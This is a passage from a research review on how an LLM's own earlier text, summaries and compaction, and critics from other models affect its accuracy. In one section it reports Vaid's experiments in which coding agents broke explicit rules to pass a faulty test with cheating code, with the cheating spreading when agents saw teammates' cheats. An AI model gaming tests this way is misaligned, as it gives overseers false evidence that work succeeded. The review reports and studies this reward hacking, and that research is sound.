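This is better evidence for self-conditioning than most, because the replies were on-policy and the problems had an answer key. But the recovery was incomplete, so something else also makes instructions given gradually hard to follow. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the drop to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean. Both explanations could be right, since a model that misreads the first message will write the kind of reply that later misleads it.

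### Restarting from the user's messages

Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025), in *ERGO*, built an automatic restart that discards the model's replies. It starts when the model suddenly becomes less certain of its words. For each token, the software computes the entropy of the model's prediction,

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

where p(v) is the probability of the next token being v and the sum runs over all possible tokens. If the model is torn equally between two tokens, H is 0.69. If it gives one of them 99%, H is 0.06. The software averages H over the whole reply and compares the result with the average for the previous reply. A rise above a set threshold triggers a reset.

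The model then rewrites all the user's messages so far into a single prompt. A new instance, with no memory of the conversation, answers that prompt, and the conversation continues from the new prompt and answer.

GPT-4o averaged 51.4% on five of Laban and colleagues' tasks when the instructions were revealed one piece at a time. With resets, it averaged 75.6%, close to the 79.2% it scored with everything in one prompt. Resets can't explain all of this gain. GPT-4o triggered about one reset per 51 pieces of instruction, and a task had about six pieces, so at most 12% of its conversations contained a reset. Even if every reset had turned a complete failure into a success, the average would have risen by only 12 points, half of the reported gain. Khalid and colleagues took the figures without resets from the earlier paper instead of rerunning those conversations, so other differences between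 the two sets of runs may account for the rest.

The results for Llama-3.1-8B are more convincing. The model triggered a reset about once every five pieces, and its average rose from 28.8% to 50.9%. Khalid and colleagues also compared ways of timing the resets for this model. On a task that required calling software functions, resets at random moments raised accuracy by 4.5 points, resets at fixed intervals by 8.5, and resets triggered by entropy by 12.5. The entropy trigger also used the fewest resets. The comparison covered only 50 questions per task, but it suggests timing matters.

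Llama did no better when any rise in entropy triggered a reset than it did with the chosen threshold. Every rewrite can lose a detail, and on a task that involved captioning large tables, which the model struggled to rewrite, it scored slightly lower with resets than without them. The method also assumes that everything important came from the user. In an open-ended conversation, a reset would delete any name, plan or result the model had introduced, even if both sides now depended on it.

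### Training on cleaned histories

A developer who controls the training can leave the history in place and teach the model to be less influenced by it. *MAIGO* (2026) describes one method, in which the model works through a conversation where the user reveals the task gradually, so it reads its own earlier replies, including the bad ones. For each middle turn, the training software also computes what the model would predict if it saw the user's messages without those replies. Training then moves the model's predictions with the full history toward its predictions without the replies.

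The model acts as its own teacher, and the method needs no answer key. It also trains on the model's own mistakes, which avoids the problem Wu and colleagues had when a skill learned on artificial errors didn't carry over to natural ones. Once trained, the model can take an ordinary, uncleaned conversation as input.

*Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) uses a similar method, in which the teacher gets the whole task in a single turn and the student gets it over several. After this training, models with 3 to 14 billion parameters reached 92% to 100% of their single-turn performance. But the teacher is only as good as the model is in a clean context, so the method can't correct mistakes the model would make even with no history.

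### How much history real conversations need

In these experiments, every message was part of one task, but people often change the subject. Huang and colleagues therefore also took 350 real conversations of five to ten exchanges from two public collections. They had GPT-5.2 and three open-weight models (GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B) answer the user's later messages under five versions of the context. GPT-5 compared each answer from a reduced context with the answer from the full one for quality and for staying on topic. The table gives the number of models, out of four, that did about as well or better with the reduced context.

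| What the model reads besides the current message | Quality | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages and one-sentence summaries of the replies | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Only the latest exchange | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| User's messages only | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

"About as well" is a lenient standard here, since it allows a gap of up to ten percentage points between the two confidence intervals. Still, the summaries often did better than the full replies, and the shorter contexts were about an eighth as long. Removing all the replies reduced quality modestly, while removing the whole history reduced it greatly.

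One reason is that many messages don't depend on the history. GPT-5 classified 36.4% of the later messages as new requests that a model could answer without the history. Another 30.5% were follow-ups with specific feedback, such as a request to use Python instead of Java, which a model can often act on by starting again from the user's messages. The remaining 33.1% referred back without such detail. If a user writes that "the second one" doesn't work, a model without its earlier reply can't tell what the second one was.

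Old replies can also cause new errors. In one conversation, a user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for plotting complex data in two dimensions, and three messages later asked for code that used a different method, t-SNE. With its earlier reply in the context, the model copied the Jaccard distance metric from the UMAP code into the t-SNE code, where it caused a bug. Without that reply, the model wrote correct code. The metric hadn't been a mistake in the UMAP code, so a reviewer looking for errors in the history would have had no reason to remove it.

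A summary helped in a similar case. A user had asked for a function that divides text into segments, and the reply was about 36,000 characters long. Three messages later, the user asked for a different function. With the full history, the model mostly reused the old code and never wrote the requested function. With a one-sentence summary, the model had the topic of the earlier exchange but no code to copy, and it wrote the new function.

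Huang and colleagues call such carry-over context pollution. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 as an annotator, and it found pollution in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2 (14.3%), affecting 39.3% of the conversations. To test whether the length of the context alone caused it, the researchers took the 96 replies in the three most common categories, replaced the earlier model turns with unrelated text of the same length, and had GPT-5.2 answer again. The annotator found no pollution in the new replies.

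The test makes length an unlikely cause. However, the result was close to guaranteed, because the annotator was looking for material carried over from earlier replies and the new history no longer contained any. The researchers also didn't rerun GPT-5.2 with the original history, which would have shown how many of the 96 replies change by chance.

The study's output limits may also favour the shorter contexts. Two of the models had low limits, 1,024 tokens for Qwen3-4B and 2,048 for GPT-OSS-20B, and the judge flagged some of their answers for stopping midway. Summarising the history made answers about 25% shorter, so some of these answers may have won only because they were complete.

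The replies in the history were also off-policy, meaning they came from the original chatbots and not from the models under test. In a test that used each model's own replies, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B did better without them in the history, while Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 still did better with them. The researchers didn't repeat the test of summaries with the models' own replies.

Ideally, the software would decide turn by turn whether to keep the replies. Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict when the full history would work better. Its predictions were moderately accurate, with an F1 of 0.61, but using them preserved over 99% of the full history's performance with 87% of the tokens. A user's message is apparently a weak predictor of whether the old replies will be needed.

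### What compaction drops and alters

One-sentence summaries leave the user's messages intact, but when an agent compacts its history, a single summary replaces most of what it has read and done, including search results and test outcomes. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studied how compaction goes wrong in agents that browse the web and repair software.

In three real examples, a summary of the agent's history omitted or distorted information the agent needed. In a search for a person's first name, the agent had partly verified Tom and had yet to check Declan and Brian. The summary listed only Declan and Brian as awaiting verification, and the agent never returned to Tom, the correct answer. In a programming task, the agent had to remove calls to a function from one file and leave another file alone. In the summary, this became an instruction to remove the function everywhere,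 and the program broke. In another search, the agent had identified an 18-inch performer as Tom Thumb, but the summary named someone else, and the agent spent the rest of the run searching for the wrong person.

About 90% of the failures were omissions, as in the first example. Omissions are hard to catch by comparing a summary with its source, because a summary that leaves something out doesn't contradict the source. The checker would have to know which facts the agent will need later, and nobody knows that when the summary is checked.

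The agent's later behaviour doesn't reveal the error either, because after compaction the agent reads only the summary and acts consistently with it. If the summary wrongly lists only Declan and Brian as remaining, the agent will check those two, and its work will look sensible.

Slipstream avoids this by letting the agent continue for a few steps with its full history while the summary is being prepared. A judge, by default the same model, then compares the summary with those steps. If the agent went on to verify Tom and the summary doesn't mention Tom, the judge rejects the summary and the system fills in what is missing. A few steps are usually enough, since 97% of the errors in web browsing first showed in the next step, and 88% of those in programming showed within three.

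On software issues from SWE-bench, replacing ordinary compaction with this method raised the success rate of the small model Qwen3.5-9B from 23.4% to 29.8%, from 22.0% to 30.8%, or from 20.4% to 29.2%, depending on how often the agent compacted its history. With a larger model the gains were 2.6 to 6.6 points, and on web browsing they were 1.3 to 4.6 points. Running the two processes in parallel without the judge gave about the same accuracy as ordinary compaction, so the gain came from the judge's check.

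The judge rejected 5.4% to 8.5% of the summaries in the programming tasks. Even this low rate could explain such gains, because an agent compacts its history repeatedly. At the default setting, it did so whenever the context reached about a fifth of the length of an average run, or roughly five times per run. If each summary independently has a 7% chance of a serious fault, the chance that at least one of five summaries has such a fault is 1 − 0.93⁵, or about 30%.

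Chen, Pan and colleagues showed that some of the harm from compaction is avoidable. They didn't run the agents without any compaction, so their study can't show whether a faulty summary is worse than a long history full of old mistakes.

### Agents that repeat work after compaction

Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared agents with and without compaction in *Same Context, Different Agents*. Seven models answered 1,514 questions that required searching files, databases, documents and sometimes the web. With compaction on, the agent rewrote a short working memory after every step, recording the goal, the finished work, the computed values with their evidence, and any open items.

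The models fell into three groups by how they worked without help. The strongest (Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra) inspected the data carefully, and compaction lowered their accuracy by 2.0 points on average. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 often answered without looking at the data, and their accuracy hardly changed (+0.3). Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash tended to give up, and their accuracy fell by 1.2 points.

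Compaction's effect varied with task length, which the averages don't show. For the two models that tended to give up, the effect was 2.5 points more favourable on the longest third of tasks than on the rest, and they gave up less often on those long tasks. On short tasks they lost 8 points. A short history contains little that needs removing, but each rewrite can still lose information.

Compaction also made agents repeat themselves. In one case, GPT-5.5 was asked which of four stock exchanges had the highest average market value among mining firms. It answered in five to seven calls without compaction, but with compaction it recorded the same answer by the ninth call and then kept "verifying" it for about 300 more actions. On DataClaw, one of the five benchmarks, 42% of GPT-5.5's runs reached 100 or more calls with compaction, while none did without it, and the cost rose eightfold.

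Lost facts don't explain most of these loops. For most models, the working memory kept 92% to 100% of the values computed on that benchmark, and 81% of the repeated actions by GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 re-checked a value that was still in memory. The loops may have occurred because the memory kept the value but not a full record of how often the agent had checked it. A model that distrusts its result would then see the same open question at every step and check again. A full transcript would at least show the repeated checks.

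Compaction raised the cost per task by a factor of 1.2 to 1.8. It kept each prompt to about three times the length of the first, compared with fourteen times without it, but every step needed an extra call to rewrite the memory.

### Removing finished work by rule

*Beyond Compaction* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026) describes a way to trim an agent's history without asking a model to summarise all of it. The agent marks the start and end of each stretch of work and labels it as exploration, such as reading files, or action, such as editing them. For each action, it names the explorations that the action relied on. When the context exceeds a limit, a fixed program removes the oldest finished actions first, because their results are already in the files. The program can remove an exploration only after removing every action that relied on it, and it never removes the user's messages.

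To test this, the researchers compared GPT-5.4's performance when it did all of a benchmark's tasks one after another in a single session, with the context held to 80,000 tokens, and when it did each task in a fresh session. On 89 tasks in a command-line terminal, it succeeded 68.25% of the time in the single session and 68.40% in fresh sessions. On three other benchmarks, the results differed by at most three points, within the normal variation between runs.

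This is encouraging but limited evidence about self-conditioning. Dozens of earlier tasks, including many failures, did no measurable harm to later ones. But the tasks were unrelated, and the researchers didn't run the same sequence with a full history or with compaction, so it isn't clear whether the earlier failures would have done harm if they had stayed in the history.

The researchers compared their method with compaction only in a small case study. In one sequence of tasks on the Linux kernel, the agent first added a new system function and then had to make its output available elsewhere. The agent with compaction had a description of what the function did but had lost the implementation details, so it had to explore the code again. The agent with rule-based removal still had those details, but it later got stuck in a loop while setting up an emulator and needed help from a person.

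Removing too much history made agents repeat work here too. With a limit of about 50,000 tokens, accuracy held up, but the agent reread code, and some tasks took twice as long.

The method keeps some model-written summaries. When the agent finishes an exploration, it writes a short description of what it learned. If it misread a file, the error may remain in that description after the file's text has been removed.

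### How a summary turns a mistake into a fact

The failures in *Slipstream* began when the summary lost or changed correct information. A summary can also be faithful to the history and carry over a mistake already in it. For example, an agent might see a test fail and write that an outdated cache is probably the cause. It tries two fixes based on this, and neither works. When the context fills up, it writes in the summary that starts the new session that the failure comes from an outdated cache and that two fixes remain incomplete.

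The model writes the summary with the whole faulty history in its context, so if self-conditioning has led it to treat the cache theory as correct, the summary will probably do the same. Resetting the context afterwards comes too late to prevent this.

Summarising also removes material that could have exposed the mistake. The original history contained the test's error message, the word "probably" and two failed fixes, all of which gave a careful reader reason to doubt the theory. The summary keeps the conclusion but little of this evidence, so a model reading it fresh may be less biased towards the theory than the old session was, but has less information for judging whether the theory is right.

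The summary may then carry more authority in the new context than the original remark did. Software often places a summary at the start of the session, in a user or system message, and tells the model to continue from it. In Chen, Su and colleagues' experiment with role labels, a model became far more likely to adopt a false claim in a memory block when told to treat the memory as true. An instruction to continue from the summary is milder, but it also gives the model no reason to check the summary's claims.

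A reset can reduce new errors but fail to correct an old one. A short summary with one wrong value contains far fewer examples of bad work than a history of forty failed steps, so the model may make fewer new mistakes. But the summary also leaves out evidence that could contradict the wrong value. In Serval's ledger experiment, a single false count in an otherwise correct history kept every later count wrong.

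Slipstream's check would probably miss this kind of error. The judge compares the summary with what the agent does next in its original context. If the agent is already working from the cache theory, both its next steps and the summary will rely on it, so the judge will find that they agree.

ERGO rebuilds the prompt from the user's messages, which avoids most of the problem by keeping the model's theory out of the new prompt. But this also discards the agent's real discoveries along with its mistakes, which is acceptable for a short arithmetic problem but not after a day's work on a program.

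For longer work, a handover file can point to evidence that the new session can check. It might name the failing test and the command that runs it, and list the cache theory as an idea that two attempts failed to confirm. The model doesn't have to write down all of the state. Semenov and Dorofeev's software, for example, takes the current list of changed files directly from the project and shows it to the agent at every turn.

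Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends keeping the original record unaltered and storing summaries separately, with each item marked by its source. Someone can then rebuild a faulty summary from the record. If a summary overwrites the history, the details it left out are lost.

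## Review by a different model

A fresh context, a new role label and a cleared history all leave the model's weights unchanged. An external critic has different weights and usually different training data, so it may detect errors that the model that wrote the text cannot. A test of what the different weights add should compare the critic with the writing model reviewing in a fresh context, not in the original conversation.

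### The errors that remain after a review

Let e be the share of answers that are wrong, b the share of those errors that the critic cannot see, and d the share of the remaining errors that it detects. If the author then fixes every error the critic detects, the share of wrong answers after the review is

e(b + (1 − b)(1 − d))

This is a simple case of a formula that Gutiérrez (2026) derives in *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks*.

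Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 of 100 answers are wrong. A same-model critic that is blind to half of these errors and detects 60% of the others catches 6 and leaves 14. A different model that is blind to only 20% of the errors and also detects 60% of the others catches 9.6 on average and leaves 10.4. But a weaker reviewer with the same 20% blindness and a detection rate of only 30% leaves 15.2, more than the same-model critic leaves.

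Repeating a review helps only with errors that the critic can detect. In the example, at least 10 of the 20 errors would remain however many times the same model reviewed the work, compared with at least 4 for the different model. Gutiérrez proves that, in general, adding critics with the same blind spot cannot bring the error rate below e × b. Going lower requires new evidence, tools, human expertise or a critic with a different blind spot.

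Dividing errors into visible and invisible ones is a simplification, because a critic may notice some errors only once in fifty reviews. A single review also can't measure b, since an error the critic missed could belong to either group. Authors also don't fix every error that a check finds. The terminal agents that Luo and colleagues studied repaired only about half of the errors they caught. At that rate, 15.2 wrong answers would remain after the careful outside critic's review in the example, instead of 10.4.

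### Three outside reviewers

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, October 2026) reuses the 30 Korean items with 150 planted errors from Song's Cross-Context Review. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the items. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each reviewed every item three times with the original request and three times without it. These and the earlier same-model reviews made up 900 planned sessions. Song analysed 856, excluding 14 that failed and the 30 whose origin was doubtful.

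The table compares the reviewers when each saw only the item, in a new session.

| Reviewer | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5 | 39.8 | 32.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.2 | 29.3 | 29.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (the author) | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2 | 23.9 | 27.0 |

None of the outside reviewers differed significantly from Claude in F1, with or without the request. A test on 30 items can easily miss a difference of a few points, so this doesn't show that they were equally good.

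Claude and GPT-5.4 found partly different errors. In the first run, Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. They found 35 of the same errors and 85 in total. The Jaccard index, which divides the errors both found by the errors at least one found, is therefore 35/85, or 41.2%. This is more overlap than chance would produce. If they had found errors independently, they would have shared only about 24 and found about 96 in total.

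Together, one review by each model found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%, a significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.006). Both pairs were favourable because they included Claude's first run, which found 56 errors, while its other two runs found only 37 and 29. Across all combinations of runs, the mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and the pairs of Claude reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%.

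The gain could come from GPT-5.4 being a different model from Claude or a better reviewer. Of the 145 errors on which Song could make the comparison, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 and the mixed pair found 82, not a significant difference. Much of the gain over two Claude reviews may therefore come from using a stronger reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also a different model from Claude, but on its own it did no better.

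Song's study cannot separate the two explanations because Claude wrote all the items. To separate them, each model would have to write items as well as review them. If each model found more errors in the other's items than the other model did, the difference between the models would matter. If GPT-5.4 found more errors in both sets, its ability would explain the result. GPT-5.4 also ran inside a program that could read files in its working directory. There is no record of which directory that was, so GPT-5.4 may have had access to the answer file, although none of its findings mentions it.

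The best reviewer seemed to depend on the kind of work. On the Python code, Claude's F1 was 40.7%, while GPT-5.4's was 29.8% without the request and 37.2% with it. On the technical tutorials, Claude scored 24.5% and GPT-5.4 scored more than 40%. Song did not test these differences for significance, but on the tutorials all six combinations of outside model and prompt scored higher than all four kinds of same-model review.

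Planted errors may again make the remedy look better than it is. Song also reanalysed an existing collection of 649 wrong responses by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, which contained the models' own mistakes. A review by the responding model plus one by Claude 3 Opus caught 0.5 percentage points more of the wrong responses than two reviews by the responding model (95% interval −1.2 to 2.2). These models date from early 2024 and only had to say whether a response contained an error, so the result doesn't refute the main finding, but it leaves the gain unconfirmed for models' own mistakes.

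### How often models share their mistakes

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had models solve problems from nine sets, including Sudoku, school mathematics and science questions, and had models judge whether the solutions were correct. The study used 37 models. The judge saw only the problem and the solution, so even a model judging its own work did so in a fresh context.

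Their measure, verifier gain, is the share of accepted solutions that are right minus the share of all solutions that are right. Suppose 60 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 54 of them and 16 of the 40 wrong ones. Then 54 of the 70 accepted solutions are right, or 77%, and the gain is 17 percentage points.

The gain was largest when the solver and judge came from different model families and smallest when a model judged itself. Judges also accepted more wrong solutions when their own solutions were more similar to the solver's. Strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from judging themselves. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models had already checked their work while solving. They point to phrases such as "let me check", which appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for two older families.

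Unlike Song's, this design holds the judge's ability constant, because it compares how one judge treats its own solutions and those of other models. But it doesn't hold the difficulty of the errors constant. A strong model's own errors fall on problems it finds hard, whereas a weaker solver also fails on problems the strong model can solve. Some of the extra gain may therefore come from errors that are easier to catch rather than from the models having different blind spots.

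A critic that works out its own answer and compares it with the author's will miss any mistake they share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from a public leaderboard. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the wrong options would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance.

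Models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. Some agreement would be expected even without a common flaw, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If the answer key was wrong, two strong models that both gave the true answer would also be counted as sharing an error. Still, when Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, the grading model overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer.

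Work from 2026 explains why choosing a critic from another family may buy less than one would hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors (0 if they are unrelated), then the rate at which both accept one is

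p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance. Suppose, for illustration, that each model accepts 20% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, 9.8% of false claims are accepted by both models. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but halving the rate at which one model accepts false claims, to 10%, reduces it to 6.3%.

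The two correlations in this example come from a study by Gorbett and colleagues, who trained simple classifiers to read a verdict on each claim from the internal activity of 15 open-weight models. With one type of classifier, the average error correlation was 0.36 for two models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. Yet the rate of jointly accepted false claims was only slightly lower across families (8.9%) than within them (9.8%). With another type of classifier, this rate was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the models shared a family. The models judged a fixed list of claims, and Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may correlate more when one model judges what another has written.

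Larger panels run into the same limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. People had labelled each item 100 times, and the majority counted as correct. For n judges with an average error correlation φ, a standard formula gives the number of independent votes to which the panel is equivalent:

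n / (1 + (n − 1)φ)

With a correlation of 0.391, the nine judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, almost the same as its best member (71.8%), while nine independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. On a second set of items, the best member was 6.5 points more accurate than the panel. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items in the first set, so even a unanimous verdict could be wrong.

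Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), so neither voting among the models nor picking the best model for each problem could score above 94.8%. The correlations between pairs of models would imply that all fail on about 2% of problems, so pairwise comparisons understate how often all the models fail together. The limit applies strictly only to choosing among the models' answers. A critic might still notice a flaw in a solution to a problem that it couldn't solve.

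A developer choosing a critic should therefore look first at how many of the author's actual errors it catches. Whether the critic comes from a different model family is a reasonable second criterion, most useful for choosing between critics of similar ability.

### Returning the critique to the author

The simplest way to return a critic's findings is to paste them into the original conversation and ask for a correction. But the mistake is still in the conversation, so the model reads it along with the criticism while writing the new version. In *Contextual Drag*, wrong drafts still lowered accuracy on most tasks even when the model was told in the prompt that they were wrong.

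Rejected work can also influence other agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty and failed every correct program. The instructions forbade getting around a test, for example by writing code that recognises the test's input and returns the wrong value needed to pass. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed the test or report that the task was impossible. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated.

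In most of the experiments, agents could also read a record of their teammates' submissions. In one, an AI reviewer accepted or rejected each submission, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. After each cheat, another agent saw it in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, and 59 of these 172 agents (34%) also cheated. The 7% baseline comes from a separate experiment, so the size of the increase is only approximate.

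Rejecting a cheat made agents less likely to copy it. When the record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 96% of agents copied it. When the record also said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate, 68% did. The rate probably stayed high because the record still contained code that passed the test, and no honest submission could pass it. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting the rejected cheat from the record would stop the spread, but did not try it.

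These rejected cheats were other agents' text, so the result is not evidence of self-conditioning. In one condition, Vaid presented a cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, and 72 of 84 agents copied it, compared with all 84 when it appeared as a teammate's. But that cheat was planted and marked as accepted, so the study does not show what an agent does with its own work after a critic has rejected it. Unlike an ordinary mistake, a cheat is also a temptation. Models differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

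An explanation reduced cheating more than a verdict did, provided it came before the record marked the cheat as accepted. When the record had no labels, the number of cheating agents fell from 54 of 84 to 18 when an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in a chat message. Once the record had marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after such a warning.

Starting with a fresh context also helped. Some agents went on to a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Most of the influence of the earlier cheat apparently did not pass into the notes.

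This suggests giving the critique and the task to a new session. If the work is short, the new session can redo it without seeing the faulty draft. If the work is a long document or program, the new session can correct the file, and later work can start from the corrected version. The old conversation may be good enough for a single clear fix, since the models in Guey and Bougault's experiment accepted most good edits to their own drafts in the same conversation. Neither Song nor Vaid compared these ways of returning a critique, so the evidence for choosing among them is indirect.

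### False alarms and spoiled work

The formula for remaining errors assumes that a review never does harm. In practice, critics also object to correct work, and its author sometimes gives in. The outside reviewers in *When Does a Second Model Help?* reported an average of 3.8 problems per review that matched no planted error. Song did not check by hand how many of these were real errors.

External critics also raise some false alarms because of gaps in their own knowledge. Song used keywords to attribute 187 of the 1,995 unmatched findings (9.4%) to this cause. In 136 of them, the reviewer objected that a feature or tool connected with the author model did not exist. Reviewers' severity labels were not much help in sorting the findings, because the outside reviewers called 55% of their unmatched findings major or critical, compared with 70% of their correct ones.

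False alarms can cancel most of the benefit of a review. In the invented example, 80 of the 100 answers were right. If the better critic wrongly objects to 10% of these, it raises 8 false alarms along with its 9.6 correct objections. If the author then replaces all 8 of those right answers with wrong ones, 18.4 answers are wrong after the review, only slightly fewer than the original 20. With the same-model critic and the same rate of false alarms, 22 would be wrong, more than without a review.

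The ratio of correct to false alarms gets worse as the author model gets more accurate. If only 5 of the 100 answers are wrong at the start, the better critic raises 2.4 correct alarms and 9.5 false ones. A critic that helps a weak model can therefore harm a strong one.

Developers have tried to get better critics by training models for the job. OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024), an early example, was a version of GPT-4 trained to point out bugs in ChatGPT's code, partly using bugs that people inserted by hand. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) shows that a trained critic can be accurate and still do damage. Its critic was a small model trained to read an agent's run as it unfolds and predict whether the run will fail. On new tasks the critic's AUROC was 0.94, so it could nearly always tell a failing run from a successful one.

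When the critic predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. The software could intervene up to three times per run. The researchers tried both methods with and without an adjustment to the critic's confidence. The table gives success rates without a critic and with the best of the four versions. HotPotQA questions require facts from several articles.

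| Agent | HotPotQA, without and with critic (%) | ALFWorld, without and with critic (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.0, 54.7 | 5.8, 8.6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3, 70.3 | 14.7, 15.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0, 38.5 | 16.1, 16.6 |

On HotPotQA, even the best version of the critic helped none of the agents, and MiniMax-M2.1 lost about 26 points. On the GAIA questions, the same agent fell from 46.7% to at best 16.7%. The critic helped only in the ALFWorld household simulation, where the agents nearly always failed.

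Vasudev and colleagues explain the pattern by counting two kinds of change. Let f be the share of runs that would fail without the critic, r the share of those that the critic turns into successes, and s the share of otherwise successful runs that it spoils. The success rate then changes by

f × r − (1 − f) × s

In a pilot on ALFWorld with Qwen3-8B, 89% of runs failed without the critic (f). The critic rescued about 12% of those (r) and spoiled about 56% of the runs that would have succeeded (s). Because so few runs would have succeeded, the formula still gives a gain of about 4.5 points. If only half the runs had been failing, the same r and s would give a loss of 22 points. The break-even failure rate is s / (r + s), so this agent has to fail more than 82% of the time for the critic to help.

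Better prediction would not have solved the problem, since Vasudev and colleagues calculate that even a perfect predictor would add only 4 to 8 points. Critics with 14 billion parameters were also no more accurate than the original with 0.6 billion. How the agent handled an interruption mattered more. For all three agents on HotPotQA, undoing the last action did less harm than adding a warning, by about two to five points. This fits the idea that removing a bad step is better than commenting on it, although the differences are small and did not appear consistently on the other tasks.

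The critic's output was only a warning that failure was likely, without a reason, so the agent had nothing specific to fix. A reviewer who points to a faulty line may spoil fewer good runs, and the author can test the objection before acting on it. Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating r and s on about 50 tasks before letting a critic interrupt runs. If the critic would spoil more runs than it rescues, they suggest letting the agent finish several attempts and using the critic only to choose among them, which leaves the good attempts intact.

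## How an agent's earlier text shapes its description of itself

An agent may build on its earlier statements that it is cautious, that it enjoyed a conversation or that it met a supplier last week, just as it may build on a wrong total. People can check some of these self-descriptions more fully than others.

### Four kinds of self-description

Some of an agent's self-descriptions are factual claims that can be checked, even if the agent can't see the evidence. If it says "I sent the invoice this morning", the logs show whether it did. Claims about which model it runs on and which tools it has are of the same sort.

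Other self-descriptions are predictions, such as "I will ask you before I delete any files". Nobody can check this prediction when the agent writes it, but an experimenter can later give the agent many chances to delete files and count how often it asks first.

A statement about values or character, such as "I care more about accuracy than speed", is harder to test because people can disagree about which of the agent's choices count as evidence and how many exceptions the statement allows.

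No accepted test can check whether a model's reports of inner states, such as "I found that conversation moving", are accurate. An experimenter can therefore measure whether the reports change, but not whether they become more accurate.

When an agent's description of itself shifts during a conversation, its own earlier text is only one possible cause. The user may have argued for the new view, the topic may have led to it, or the context may have grown long. In an ordinary conversation, all of these change together.

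### Personality tests during a conversation

*Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* (Choi, Hong and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison of nine models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Pairs of agents with no assigned character discussed 36 personal themes, such as their ideal dinner guest and things they regretted not having told someone. After the 12th, 24th and 36th themes, the models filled in psychological questionnaires with the conversation so far in their context.

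The questionnaires produced 40 scores per model. During the conversation, 23 of these showed no significant change for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with seven for the much larger Llama 3.1 405B and five for GPT-4o. Assigning a character made Llama 3.1 405B more stable but had little effect on GPT-4o.

The larger models invented more details about their own lives, while the smaller ones more often answered that they were AI systems. Choi, Hong and colleagues suggest that the larger models then took the invented details as information about themselves. This would be self-conditioning, but the experiment doesn't test it, because the partner's answers were also in the context, the themes changed between questionnaires, and the conversation grew longer. Swapping an agent's invented childhood for a different one, with everything else unchanged, would have tested this directly.

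### Which conversations move a model from its default character

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher et al., 2026) used a model's internal activity, instead of its questionnaire answers, to measure drift. The researchers had three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost, and averaged each model's activity for each role. The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average across these roles to the model's activity as its default character, the helpful assistant its developers trained it to be. A model's position along the axis during a reply indicates how close it is to that default.

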